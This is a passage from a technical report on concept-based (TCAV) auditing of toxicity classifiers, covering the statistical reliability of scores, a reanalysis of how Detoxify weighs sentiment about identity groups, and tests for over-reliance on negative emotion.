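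Wenkmann and Garreau tested this on image, tabular and text classifiers. For text, they used the film review classifier, a BERT model for IMDB reviews, and the three sets of adjectives. They computed CAVs at two layers with between 10 and 300 random examples, 50 CAVs at a time, and repeated the whole procedure ten times. They then fitted curves to the variance of the scores, from which one can calculate typical standard deviations:

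| CAV | Layer | With 10 random texts | With 300 random texts | Limit of the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Logistic regression | 4 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Support vector machine | 2 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Support vector machine | 4 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Difference of means | 2 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Difference of means | 4 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

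Using 30 times as many random texts hardly steadies the scores with a support vector machine at layer 4, but with a difference of means the scores become much steadier and the curves have almost no floor. The paper attributes the floor largely to borderline comments. However, the fitted curves for the trained CAVs also level off above zero, unlike those for the difference of means. Some of the remaining variation in the scores may therefore come from trained CAVs that had not yet settled at 300 examples.

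These results support using the difference of means for text. Computing it is also about 46 times faster on average than training a linear classifier, according to a 2025 comparison that Wenkmann and Garreau cite.

For a tester who needs a stable CAV, for example to remove a concept from a classifier later, they recommend a difference of means with as many random examples as possible. For a stable score, they recommend dividing the random examples among several runs and averaging the scores. The variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs, so ten independent runs would reduce a standard deviation of 0.15 to about 0.05.

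This averaging reduces only the variation from the random texts. Wenkmann and Garreau also varied the number of concept examples, and again the CAVs became more stable with more examples, while the scores were less predictable. They caution that a larger set can still represent the concept badly.

### One CAV with graded votes

Schnoor and colleagues question the practice of dividing the examples. In the ordinary score, each test comment casts a vote of 1 if its sensitivity is positive and 0 if not. Their alternative, α-TCAV, uses all the examples for a single CAV and lets each comment cast a vote between 0 and 1 that depends on how certain the sign is:

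vote = Φ(*S* / *τ*)

Here *S* is the comment's sensitivity, and *τ* is the standard deviation that *S* would have if the tester drew new concept and random texts. Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so Φ(*x*) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below *x*. The α-TCAV score is the average of the votes.

The tester does not need to build many CAVs to find *τ*. For a difference of means, it is enough to multiply each text's representation by the test comment's gradient, and to calculate the variance of the results for the concept texts and the random texts separately:

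*τ*² = (variance for concept texts) / (number of concept texts) + (variance for random texts) / (number of random texts)

If both variances are 2 and there are 100 texts of each kind, *τ*² is 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04 and *τ* is 0.2. A comment with a sensitivity of 0.1 then counts as Φ(0.5) = 0.69, where ordinary TCAV would count it as 1. If another draw of texts changed the sensitivity to −0.1, the comment would count as 0.31, while its value in ordinary TCAV would drop from 1 to 0.

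The probability that the true sensitivity is positive is 0.69 if the errors are normally distributed and the tester had no reason to expect one value over another before seeing the data. Schnoor and colleagues also give a flatter version of the vote, which has the same expected value as averaging over several runs and a variance that is no larger.

They object to splitting because each CAV then rests on fewer texts and is noisier, which pulls the average score towards 0.5. Suppose a comment's true sensitivity is 0.4 and *τ* is 0.2 with all the texts. The estimated sensitivity is positive with a probability of Φ(2) = 0.98. If the tester divides both kinds of text among five runs, *τ* rises to 0.2 × √5 = 0.45 in each run, and the expected share of positive votes drops to 0.81. The average over five runs varies less than a single vote, but it understates how clear the effect is.

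The two papers disagree less than it seems, because they divide different examples among the runs. Wenkmann and Garreau use all the concept examples in every run and divide only the random ones. Random text is easy to collect, so each run can still have thousands of random comments, and little is lost by dividing them. Schnoor and colleagues assume that the tester also divides the concept examples, and splitting 100 carefully chosen sentences into five sets of 20 loses much more. A sensible compromise is to compute one difference of means from all the texts, report the α-TCAV score, and repeat the ordinary score over several large batches of random comments for comparison with earlier studies.

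So far, the evidence for α-TCAV comes from simulations and bird photographs. On the photographs, the flatter version had the lowest variance of the methods compared, and smoothing hardly changed which concepts ranked highest. However, the results changed considerably when the researchers gave each bird species equal weight in building the reference direction. They conclude that smoothing can account for uncertainty in a CAV but cannot correct one that points towards the wrong thing.

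A vote can also be near 1 when the effect is weak. A sensitivity of 0.001 with a *τ* of 0.0002 gets a vote of almost exactly 1, because the tester can be nearly certain of its sign. A score must include the size of the sensitivities to show how much the classifier relies on a concept.

### Why the usual t-test overstates certainty

The original test checks whether the average score differs from 0.5. That makes no sense for the plain averages in the 2022 studies, where random texts score 0. Nejadgholi and colleagues therefore compared each concept with the random concept, using a t-test and a threshold of *p* < 0.001. In both cases, the t-test assumes that the scores are independent, which they aren't if the runs reuse the same texts.

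In the COVID-19 study, each of the 1,000 CAVs used five of 100 tweets, so each tweet was in about 50 CAVs. The sentiment study drew 50 of 100 sentences for each of 100 CAVs, so any two CAVs shared about 25 sentences. A t-test divides the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of runs to get the standard error. The tester can therefore make the standard error as small as desired by adding runs, without using any new texts.

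With a plain average and a linear head, it is possible to calculate how large the error is. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the concept texts' logits:

1. The mean of 100 independent texts has a true standard error of *σ*/√100 = 0.10*σ*.
2. If each run uses 50 of the 100 texts without repeats, the means vary between runs with a standard deviation of √(*σ*²/50 × (1 − 50/100)) = 0.10*σ*.
3. A t-test on 100 runs divides this by √100 and uses a standard error of 0.01*σ*.

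The t-test's standard error is ten times too small. The standard deviation between runs happens to be about the right size for the standard error. If each of 1,000 runs uses five of 100 texts, the t-test's standard error is about seven times too small. These figures apply to the mean sensitivity. The error for a TCAV score will differ because the score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities.

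The Wikipedia classifier's average score for implicit abuse was 0.32 over 1,000 runs. An ordinary t-test on those runs would put the average 23 standard errors above 0. The COVID-19 paper does not mark the score as significant, so the researchers presumably applied the test in some other way.

The test comments do not provide independent evidence either, because every comment in a run shares one CAV. A score based on 1,000 tweets is therefore less precise than it looks. With a linear head, all 1,000 tweets give the same result, so they count as a single observation.

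*Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) used a more careful design for images of skin lesions. It compared 20 runs for each concept, with new concept and random sets each time, against 20 runs in which both sets were random. It used a Welch t-test, which allows the two groups of scores to have different variances, to check whether their averages differed. It also reported the difference between the concept's average score and the average from the random runs, which is easier to interpret than a *p*-value alone.

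Some dependence between runs remained. For one type of concept, each run drew 100 images from a pool of 452, so two sets shared about 22 images on average. All 20 random comparisons also used the same random set on one side, so if that set was unusual, all 20 would be off in the same direction.

A tester can avoid most of these problems by treating the text, not the run, as the unit of evidence. There are several ways to do this:

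- Divide the concept texts into sets that do not overlap, give each its own random texts, and apply the t-test to the resulting scores. Suppose five sets of 20 sentences score 0.9, 0.7, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.8. The average is 0.76 and the standard error is 0.10, so *t* is about 2.5, short of the 2.78 needed for significance at the 5% level with five scores. If 500 overlapping runs had the same average and standard deviation, *t* would be about 25.
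- Use the bootstrap. Draw 100 texts from the 100 concept texts with repeats allowed, do the same for the random texts, recompute the score, and repeat this a few thousand times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the scores is an approximate confidence interval. More repetitions make the interval smoother but not narrower.
- Use a permutation test. Pool the concept and random texts, shuffle the labels many times, and recompute the sensitivity with each shuffle. The *p*-value is the share of shuffles that give a result at least as extreme as the real one.

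When the sentences about different groups use the same adjectives, the tester should resample adjectives instead of sentences. "Muslims are terrible" and "Women are terrible" then enter or leave the sample together, so differences between adjectives do not widen the interval for the difference between the groups.

Running many tests produces false alarms even when each test is valid. Six labels, five levels of sentiment and nine subjects make 270 tests, and at the 5% level about 13 would be significant by chance if the classifier had no real sensitivities. The Bonferroni correction would require a *p*-value below 0.05/270, or about 0.0002, for each test. The melanoma study used the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which is designed to limit the share of false alarms among the significant results. It ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no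 greater than 0.05 times its rank, divided by the number of tests. That result and all those ranked before it count as significant.

### What to report

A reader needs the following to judge a published TCAV score or to repeat the test:

1. The layer, when the tester chose it, and whether the part of the network above it is linear.
2. The method for building the CAV, including the settings of any trained classifier and its accuracy on texts it has not seen.
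3. The sources and numbers of concept texts, random texts and test comments, with the number of texts in each CAV and the amount of overlap between runs.
4. The mean logits of the concept texts and the random texts. For a plain average, also the logit that the head gives to a representation of all zeros.
5. The score of every run, or a histogram, along with the average and standard deviation.
6. The shares of positive, zero and negative sensitivities, and their typical size.
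7. The score of a random concept, computed in exactly the same way.
8. A confidence interval based on resampling texts, both for each score and for each difference between groups.
9. The number of tests, including those with unremarkable results, and the correction for multiple testing.
10. The largest acceptable gap between groups, as the tester set it before seeing any scores.

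## Testing how a toxicity classifier uses sentiment across identity groups

*Towards Procedural Fairness*, which Nejadgholi and colleagues presented at a workshop in December 2022, is the example to follow for running a concept-based test across groups. They began with sentences that name no group, to see whether the classifier uses sentiment at all. They then put group names into the same kind of sentence and checked whether the scores changed.

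The 2022 researchers believed they were the first to use TCAV to find bias in a text classifier, but Hutchinson, Pittl and Mitchell (2019) had already done so in a short paper, *Interpreting Social Respect*. It compared two versions of Perspective's toxicity model, using comments about LGBTIQ+ people as concepts. In version 1, toxic and neutral comments both scored high. In version 6, which Jigsaw had debiased, their scores were very different. Positive statements collected from LGBTIQ+ people also scored much lower in version 6 than in version 1. People had written these texts, so tone, topic and style varied together, whereas the templates in the 2022 study let a tester change the sentiment and the group separately.

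### The classifier

The study tested the "unbiased" version of Detoxify, which Laura Hanu built at Unitary, a content moderation company. This version is a RoBERTa model trained on the 1.8 million comments in the Civil Comments training set. For each label, it learned to predict the share of annotators who chose it. Nejadgholi and colleagues tested six of the seven labels, leaving out Severe Toxicity because it had almost no examples.

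The training data came from a 2019 competition in which Jigsaw asked developers to reduce identity bias. The competition's metric combined the overall AUC with the subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUCs for each identity group. Unitary built its model in 2020. Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?* explains that the company based the type of network and the training objective on top entries from the competition. Unitary trained the network to predict both the toxicity labels and the groups that a comment mentioned, and gave toxicity errors more weight when a comment mentioned a group. The model scored 0.936 on the competition's metric, compared with 0.947 for the top entry.

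The identity labels covered only groups with more than 500 examples in the test set. The model card for Unitary's *unbiased-toxic-roberta* lists nine: male, female, gay or lesbian, Christian, Jewish, Muslim, Black, white, and psychiatric or mental illness. Trans people, immigrants, and disabled people in general therefore had no label.

Nejadgholi and colleagues chose this model partly because it had been debiased, so they could test whether a classifier tuned for fair outcomes still used sentiment unequally. Its labels also come from one dataset, so differences between them can't result from datasets defining "insult" or "threat" differently.

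The study used the copy of the model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. According to the model card, the Hugging Face copies give different results from the copies in the Detoxify library, so anyone repeating the test should record which copy they use.

### Sentiment without a named group

The first experiment filled the template "They are [word]." with the 100 adjectives for each of the five sentiment levels. For each level, the researchers built 100 CAVs, each a plain average of 50 sentences, and averaged their TCAV scores on 1,000 random tweets.

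As a check, they added the sentences to random tweets and recorded how much the predicted probability rose. The table gives both results for the two labels that responded to sentiment, along with the control concepts.

| Concept | Toxicity: TCAV score | Toxicity: rise in probability | Insult: TCAV score | Insult: rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
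| Negative | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Positive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Very positive | 0 | −0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Swear words | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| Random tweets | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |

For the other four labels, every level of sentiment scored 0, except for 0.01 for very negative words on Threat. Nejadgholi and colleagues had expected those labels to depend on other things, such as profanity for Obscene and violence for Threat.

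The same concepts matter under both measures, but by different amounts. Negative sentences raised the probability of Toxicity slightly more than that of Insult, but their score on the other measure was far lower for Toxicity (0.47) than for Insult (0.77).

Nejadgholi and colleagues argue that a high score, unlike a rise in probability, shows that the classifier has learned the concept as one coherent feature. Their evidence is that the mixture of very negative and very positive sentences scored almost 0 for Toxicity. Similarly, for Insult, the mixture raised the probability by 0.09, almost as much as the negative sentences did, but its score was only 0.09.

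Averaging is the simpler explanation, and it applies even without a linear head, because a tweet's sensitivity to the average of two CAVs is the average of its sensitivities to each. Suppose a tweet's sensitivity is +1 to the CAV for very negative sentences and −3 to the CAV for very positive ones. Its sensitivity to an equal mixture is −1, which counts as 0 in the score. With four very negative sentences for every very positive one, its sensitivity is (4 × 1 − 3)/5 = +0.2, which counts as 1. The second mixture therefore gets the top score even though it is still incoherent.

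The rise in probability hides this cancellation because a probability can't fall below 0. If praise lowers a tweet's toxicity probability from 0.02 to 0.005, the probability falls by only 0.015, but the logit falls by 1.4. The check would be easier to compare with the TCAV score if it recorded logits.

### Sentiment about named groups

The second experiment used the template "[Group] are [word]." with the same five sentiment levels. Nejadgholi and colleagues took seven groups from HateCheck, a set of test sentences for hate speech classifiers: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. They added two baselines, "These people" and "These things". "These things" scored 0 at every level for every label, so the classifier did not react to criticism of objects.

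The results below come from the paper's appendix. These are the scores for Toxicity:

| Subject | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| These people | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Women | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Trans people | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0 | 0 |
| Immigrants | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0 | 0 |
| Muslims | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
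| Black people | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Gay people | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Disabled people | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For Insult:

| Subject | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| These people | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |
| Women | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trans people | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0 | 0 |
| Immigrants | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0 | 0 |
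| Muslims | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Black people | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Gay people | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0 | 0 |
| Disabled people | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

And for Identity Attack:

| Subject | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| These people | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Women | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| Trans people | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
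| Immigrants | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| Muslims | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Black people | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Gay people | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Disabled people | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The results for "these people" match what the researchers expected. Its scores for negative words are high on Toxicity and Insult, and its scores on Identity Attack are all 0 because the sentence names no identity group. The scores for women are the closest to this pattern on Toxicity and Insult.

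Sentences about gay people, Black people and Muslims score high whatever the adjective. Even very positive sentences, such as "Gay people are wonderful", score 0.93 for Toxicity and 0.99 for Identity Attack. Nejadgholi and colleagues call this over-sensitivity. Sentences about gay people also score between 0.73 and 0.88 for Sexual Explicit at every level of sentiment, while those about every other group score 0. Sentences about Muslims score 0.33 for Threat with very negative adjectives and 0.20 with neutral ones.

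Disabled people have the opposite problem. Negative sentences about them score 0.01 for Toxicity, compared with 0.83 for the same sentences about "These people". For Identity Attack, the concept that includes "Disabled people are terrible" scores 0, while equivalent sentences about each of the other six groups score 1.00.

The paper's text overstates two of these results. It describes the classifier as insensitive even to very negative words about disabled people, but the appendix gives scores of 0.41 for Toxicity and 0.70 for Insult. It also reports that "Black people are wonderful" makes the Insult label more likely, but the appendix gives a score of 0 for very positive words. The appendix probably contains an error too. For disabled people, the Obscene and Threat rows are identical to the Toxicity and Insult rows, including the standard deviations, and contradict the paper's statement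 that Muslims were the only group to affect Threat. It is safer to ignore those two rows.

The debiasing doesn't explain the pattern in any simple way. Gay people, Black people and Muslims all had identity labels in training, and they have the highest scores for positive words. The lack of a label for disabled people in general doesn't by itself explain why the classifier misses abuse of them, because trans people and immigrants had no label either, and neutral sentences about them score high.

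The group scores can also be used to test the claim about coherence. For Toxicity, very positive sentences about gay people score 0.93 and very negative sentences about Black people score 1.00. Both scores come from the same tweets, so at least 93% of those tweets must have a positive sensitivity to both sets of sentences. The average of two positive numbers is positive, so an equal mixture of the two sets would also score about 0.93 or more. Praise of one group combined with condemnation of another is hardly a coherent concept, so a high TCAV score from a plain average is not evidence of coherence.

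### Why praise can get a high score

Nejadgholi and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies too much on identity terms, and that for some groups it may be "unfairly associating positive sentiment with toxicity". The first fault is an identity offset, a fixed amount added to the logit when a group is named. The second is a different weight on sentiment for that group. This report's own analysis, below, shows that the published scores are not enough to distinguish the two.

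Suppose the average representation of a set of sentences is the sum of a part for the group's name and a part for the sentiment. Because a tweet's sensitivity is a dot product, it is also a sum of two parts. Suppose negative words contribute +2 and positive words −2, whatever the subject, while "These people" contributes 0 and the name of group A contributes +3. Suppose also that these contributions are the same for every tweet. For "These people", the sensitivities are 2 for negative sentences and −2 for positive ones, so the scores are 1 and 0. For group A, the sensitivities are 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 − 2 = 1. Both are positive, so both scores are 1.

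This looks as though the classifier ignores sentiment for group A or even treats praise as toxic. In fact, sentiment has exactly the same weight as before, and praise still lowers the logit. The table adds three more groups:

| Subject | Name contributes | Sentiment contributes | Sensitivity, negative | Sensitivity, positive | TCAV scores | Negative minus positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| These people | 0 | ±2 | 2 | −2 | 1 and 0 | 4 |
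| Group A | +3 | ±2 | 5 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 4 |
| Group B | +3 | ±0.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| Group C | −3 | ±2 | −1 | −5 | 0 and 0 | 4 |
| Group D | 0 | ±6 | 6 | −6 | 1 and 0 | 12 |

Groups A and B have the same scores, but the classifier underuses sentiment only for group B. Group C's scores resemble those for disabled people in the study, but the classifier uses sentiment normally for group C and only treats the group's name as a sign of harmlessness. Group D would pass the test with the same scores as "These people", even though sentiment counts three times as much for group D.

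The published Insult scores fit an offset well, meaning that each group's name simply moves every sentence up or down the scale. For "These people", the score drops from high to low between negative and neutral words. For trans people, immigrants, Muslims, Black people and gay people, it drops one level later, between neutral and positive words. For disabled people, it drops one level earlier. Unequal weights on sentiment could also produce this pattern, because the scores show only where the sensitivity changes sign. On Identity Attack, the scores for gay people never drop, so they give no information about the weight of sentiment.

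An identity offset is still a serious fault, because the classifier counts the word "gay" as evidence of toxicity even in a compliment. But the fault is in how the classifier uses the identity term, so a tester who reports it as unequal use of sentiment has misidentified the problem.

### Separating an identity offset from unequal use

The last column of the table suggests a better test. Subtracting the positive sentences from the negative ones about the same group removes whatever the name contributes, because the name appears in both. The result is 4 for "These people" and for groups A and C, where sentiment has equal weight, but 1 for group B and 12 for group D. In practice, the test has five steps:

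1. Fill the template with the same negative, neutral and positive adjectives for each group and for "These people".
2. For each subject, average the representations of the negative sentences, do the same for the positive ones, and subtract. Use this difference as the CAV without scaling it to length 1, since scaling would remove the differences in size that the test is looking for.
3. Compute the average sensitivity to this CAV on comments that mention the subject. To keep everything else equal, use the same comments with each subject's name inserted.
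4. Compare each group's result with the result for "These people", resampling adjectives to get a confidence interval. A difference indicates unequal use of sentiment.
5. Measure the identity offset separately. Subtract the average representation of neutral sentences about "These people" from that of neutral sentences about the group, and compute the sensitivity to the result.

The third step matters because Nejadgholi and colleagues used random tweets, most of which presumably mention none of the groups. Suppose the logit is *s* + 2*sg*, where *s* is the strength of negative sentiment and *g* is 1 if a comment mentions the group and 0 if not. Increasing *s* by 1 then raises the logit by 3 in comments that mention the group, but by only 1 in other comments. A gradient computed only on comments that don't mention the group would miss this difference.

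The test must measure the size of the sensitivities because their signs would be the same for every group in the table. Nejadgholi and colleagues added a magnitude score to the usual TCAV score for a similar reason in their 2023 study of abuse classifiers. Their magnitude score covers only positive sensitivities, so a tester comparing groups should average the negative ones as well.

With a linear head, the sensitivity to the difference between negative and positive sentences equals the difference between their mean logits, so a tester can compute it from the classifier's outputs without gradients. The comparison between groups has to use logits because probabilities can make equal sensitivities look different. Suppose the mean logits are −0.5 and −4.5 for negative and positive sentences about "These people", and 2.5 and −1.5 for those about Muslims. The difference is 4 in both cases. Converted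 to probabilities, the same logits give 0.38 and 0.01 for "These people" and 0.92 and 0.18 for Muslims. Sentiment appears to matter twice as much for Muslims, only because their logits are 3 higher, which puts them on a steeper part of the logistic curve.

Hartmann and colleagues found a related effect when they audited commercial services. Swapping identity terms changed the scores of harmless sentences more than those of hateful ones. They explain that scores have an upper limit, so an identity term can add little to an already high score.

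The subtraction also assumes that the positive adjectives are equally harmless for each group, which isn't always true. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024) collected ableist comments from social media, including one that praised someone as "so brave" for living with a disability. If a classifier has learned that such praise is condescending, it will correctly show a smaller difference between negative and positive sentences about disabled people. The tester should read the positive sentences for each group and drop any adjectives whose meaning changes from group to group.

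### Why tuning for outcomes could miss both faults

The metric that Unitary optimised may explain how an offset survived the debiasing. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) simulated several kinds of bias and checked which of their metrics detected each one. An identity offset would appear in the outcomes as one of these kinds, a score shift, in which all comments about a group score higher than comparable ones.

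The three AUCs detect a large shift in a group's scores but not a small one. Suppose harmless comments about commuters score between 0.1 and 0.2, harmless comments about Muslims score between 0.3 and 0.4, and all toxic comments score above 0.6. Every toxic comment still outranks every harmless one, so all three AUCs are 1.

Borkan and colleagues therefore proposed another metric, the Average Equality Gap. For harmless comments, it is one half minus the probability that a random comment from the background scores higher than a random comment about the group. It ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, and 0 means no shift. In the example it is 0.5. The competition's metric used only the AUCs, so developers had no incentive to remove an offset that did not put comments in the wrong order.

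Unequal use of a concept can be even harder to detect. In another simulation, one group's scores had the same averages as the background's but were more spread out. Giving sentiment more weight for that group could have this effect. None of the five metrics detected any bias.

### How far the findings extend

The study used only one sentence form, and the wording seems to matter. In its results, changing the subject from "They" to "These people" raised the Toxicity score for negative words from 0.47 to 0.83, although neither phrase names a group. A tester who used "They" as the baseline would find a much larger gap between people in general and women than one who used "These people".

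Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, tested how much template wording affects outcome measures. They trained a RoBERTa toxicity classifier on Wikipedia comments and tested it with five templates from Jigsaw and 43 rewordings that kept the meaning, such as changing "is a" to "can be described as a". They measured bias by adding up the gaps between each identity term's error rate and the overall rate. With the reworded templates, the total for false positives fell from 7.69 to 5.78, and the total for false negatives rose from 1.22 to 2.77. For one template, the gaps in false negatives more than tripled, while for another they shrank by 61%. A concept-based test should therefore use several templates and report the results for each.

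The researchers also had to choose the groups in advance, so the test could not reveal a bias against any group outside their list. The test concerns the people a text mentions and can't show whether the classifier treats writers from different groups fairly, so a classifier that penalised African-American English, for instance, could pass. The expected scores don't prove that a classifier is fair. Nejadgholi and colleagues recommend using the method together with others, and they warn that its results could help someone write abuse that the classifier will miss.

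### Later evidence on the same groups

Audits since 2022 have used other classifiers and methods, but several found a similar problem with the word "gay". Hartmann and colleagues replaced the names of marginalised groups with those of dominant groups in about 35,000 sentence pairs. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the scores of all five commercial services they tested in 2024. The average difference was 0.24 for "gay" and 0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+". The rest of each sentence stayed the same, so the differences are evidence of an offset, at least for neutral sentences, but they do not show how the services weigh sentiment.

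*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) repeated an earlier evaluation of hate speech detectors on texts written by language models. Perspective flagged 595 texts about gay people, and 508 of them (85%) were harmless. All but one of the detectors did badly on this group. The original evaluation had not found this, so the result may depend partly on the new texts.

Later evidence also suggests that classifiers miss abuse of disabled people. Phutane and colleagues had 130 disabled people rate comments from a set of 200, of which 175 were ableist. Participants gave the ableist comments an average toxicity of 7.07 on a ten-point scale, while three commercial classifiers, including Perspective, gave them an average of 2.46. But the classifiers also rated the other 25 comments as less toxic than the participants did, so part of the gap may come from people and software using the scale differently.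 The study had no comments about other groups for comparison. In the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, most services often missed implicit hate against disabled people, but on one dataset Google's service flagged nearly everything about them.

Language models used as classifiers can favour different groups. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) swapped only the identity term in hateful HateCheck templates and gave the resulting sentences to four models. Depending on the model, the swap changed the verdict for at least one group in 0.9% to 10.5% of the templates. Three of the models missed hate against women more often than they missed the same hate against other groups, by up to 8.3 percentage points. The 2022 classifier, by contrast, had come closest to the expected pattern for women.

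## Testing whether a classifier relies too much on one concept

A classifier that flags every comment containing negative words, whoever the comment is about, passes a comparison between groups. But this mistake does more harm to people who have more reason to write about bad things that have happened to them.

### Necessary and sufficient concepts

Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021), in *Cause and Effect*, define two relations between a concept and a class across a whole dataset. One of their examples is a network that diagnoses flu. Fever is necessary for the diagnosis if every patient whom the network diagnoses with flu has a fever. Fever is sufficient if the network diagnoses flu in every patient who has one. With *C* for the set of inputs that contain the concept and *T* for the set that the network assigns to the class, the definitions are:

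- Necessary: *T* ⊆ *C*
- Sufficient: *C* ⊆ *T*

Both describe what the network has learned, which may differ from the medical facts. Similarly, negative emotion is neither necessary nor sufficient for abuse, but a classifier may have learned to treat it as sufficient. In 2023 Nejadgholi and colleagues named this fault false global sufficiency. They distinguish it from a spurious correlation, in which the feature has nothing to do with the label. Negative emotion is relevant to abuse, so the classifier should keep using it but also consider the context.

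Their example of a harmless comment at risk is "We should admit that in our society, they are oppressed." People who describe discrimination against themselves or their group can hardly avoid words like "oppressed." A classifier that treats such words as enough to label a comment abusive therefore removes reports of mistreatment along with abusive comments.

The same two properties can describe a single word in a single comment. A good hate speech classifier should treat "women" as necessary in "I hate women", because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. It should not treat the word as sufficient. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) estimated sufficiency in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* by keeping the word, having a language model rewrite other parts of the sentence, and checking how often the classifier still flagged the result. For one classifier, the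 average sufficiency in hateful sentences was 0.81 for "Muslims" and 0.29 for "women". That classifier also flagged 78% of neutral and positive sentences about Muslims, but 2% of those about women, so high sufficiency was a good warning of false alarms. However, the method scores individual words, and a concept like negative emotion can come from hundreds of different words or from none in particular.

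### A challenge set from HateCheck

The direct way to test for false global sufficiency is to collect texts that all contain the concept, some abusive and some harmless. A classifier that treats the concept as sufficient will flag both kinds. Nejadgholi and colleagues took such a challenge set from HateCheck.

For *HateCheck* (2020), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 organisations that deal with online hate. They wrote 29 tests, 18 for different expressions of hate and 11 for harmless texts that resemble hate. They made most of the sentences by filling templates with the names of seven groups. Five annotators checked each sentence, and the researchers dropped any template that had produced an ambiguous one, leaving 3,728 sentences.

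The challenge set combines two of the 29 tests. It has 140 hateful descriptions, such as "[Group] are disgusting", and 140 denouncements that refer to such descriptions, such as "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting". When Röttger and colleagues tested Perspective in December 2020, it classified 95.7% of the hateful descriptions correctly but only 18.4% of the denouncements. An insulting description of a group was therefore close to sufficient for Perspective to classify a text as hateful.

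Later classifiers have done better, though not all. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested classifiers on expert-written replies to hate speech. Perspective's toxicity score flagged 20% of these replies, and GPT-4 flagged 9%. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), the language model Llama-3 misclassified 94% of HateCheck sentences like "If you say 'I hate gay people,' then you are a bigot!" One of the four newer language models in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 sentences that quote hate to challenge it. In its explanations, the model identified the quotation but still counted the quoted phrase against the sentence.

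These failures may have less to do with negative emotion than with the difference between using a phrase and mentioning it. Gligorić and colleagues separately asked GPT-4 whether each text used or mentioned the harmful language. In their combined data on hate speech and misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 16% of replies when it answered this question incorrectly and 5% when it answered correctly.

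Every harmless text in the challenge set repeats an insult, which limits what the set can show. A classifier might fail on all the denouncements and still classify "Muslims are grieving" correctly. A tester worried about people describing their own mistreatment should include sentences in which they do so.

### One number for every threshold

Nejadgholi and colleagues compared three public classifiers, all built on RoBERTa and named after their training data. Civil Comments (Civil) is the Detoxify model from the sentiment study. Jigsaw was trained on the same news comments as Civil, plus 160,000 Wikipedia comments. TweetEval was trained to recognise offensive language on about 12,000 labelled tweets.

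Because platforms choose different thresholds, the researchers measured each classifier's accuracy on the challenge set at every threshold from 0 to 1. They plotted accuracy against the threshold and defined

False_Suff = 1 − (area under the accuracy-threshold curve)

The results were 0.41 for Civil, 0.40 for Jigsaw and 0.50 for TweetEval. A higher value is supposed to mean that the classifier treats the concept as closer to sufficient.

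The paper stops at this definition, but for a set with equal numbers of abusive and harmless texts, the formula becomes much simpler:

1. At a threshold *t*, accuracy is half the share of abusive texts that score above *t* plus half the share of harmless texts that do not.
2. A text with a probability of 0.7 scores above 70% of all thresholds between 0 and 1. Averaged over all thresholds, the share of abusive texts above the threshold is therefore their mean probability, *m*₁. For harmless texts with a mean probability of *m*₀, the share below is 1 − *m*₀.
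3. The area is *m*₁/2 + (1 − *m*₀)/2, which gives

False_Suff = (1 − (*m*₁ − *m*₀)) / 2

This agrees with a theorem in *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) that a classifier's expected loss at a random threshold equals its mean absolute error, which is the average distance between its probabilities and the correct labels. Medical statisticians call the gap *m*₁ − *m*₀ the discrimination slope, and *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* uses it to compare models that predict hospital readmission.

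The three published values correspond to gaps of about 0.18, 0.20 and 0. On average, TweetEval gave the denouncements the same probability as the hateful descriptions.

### Separation and calibration

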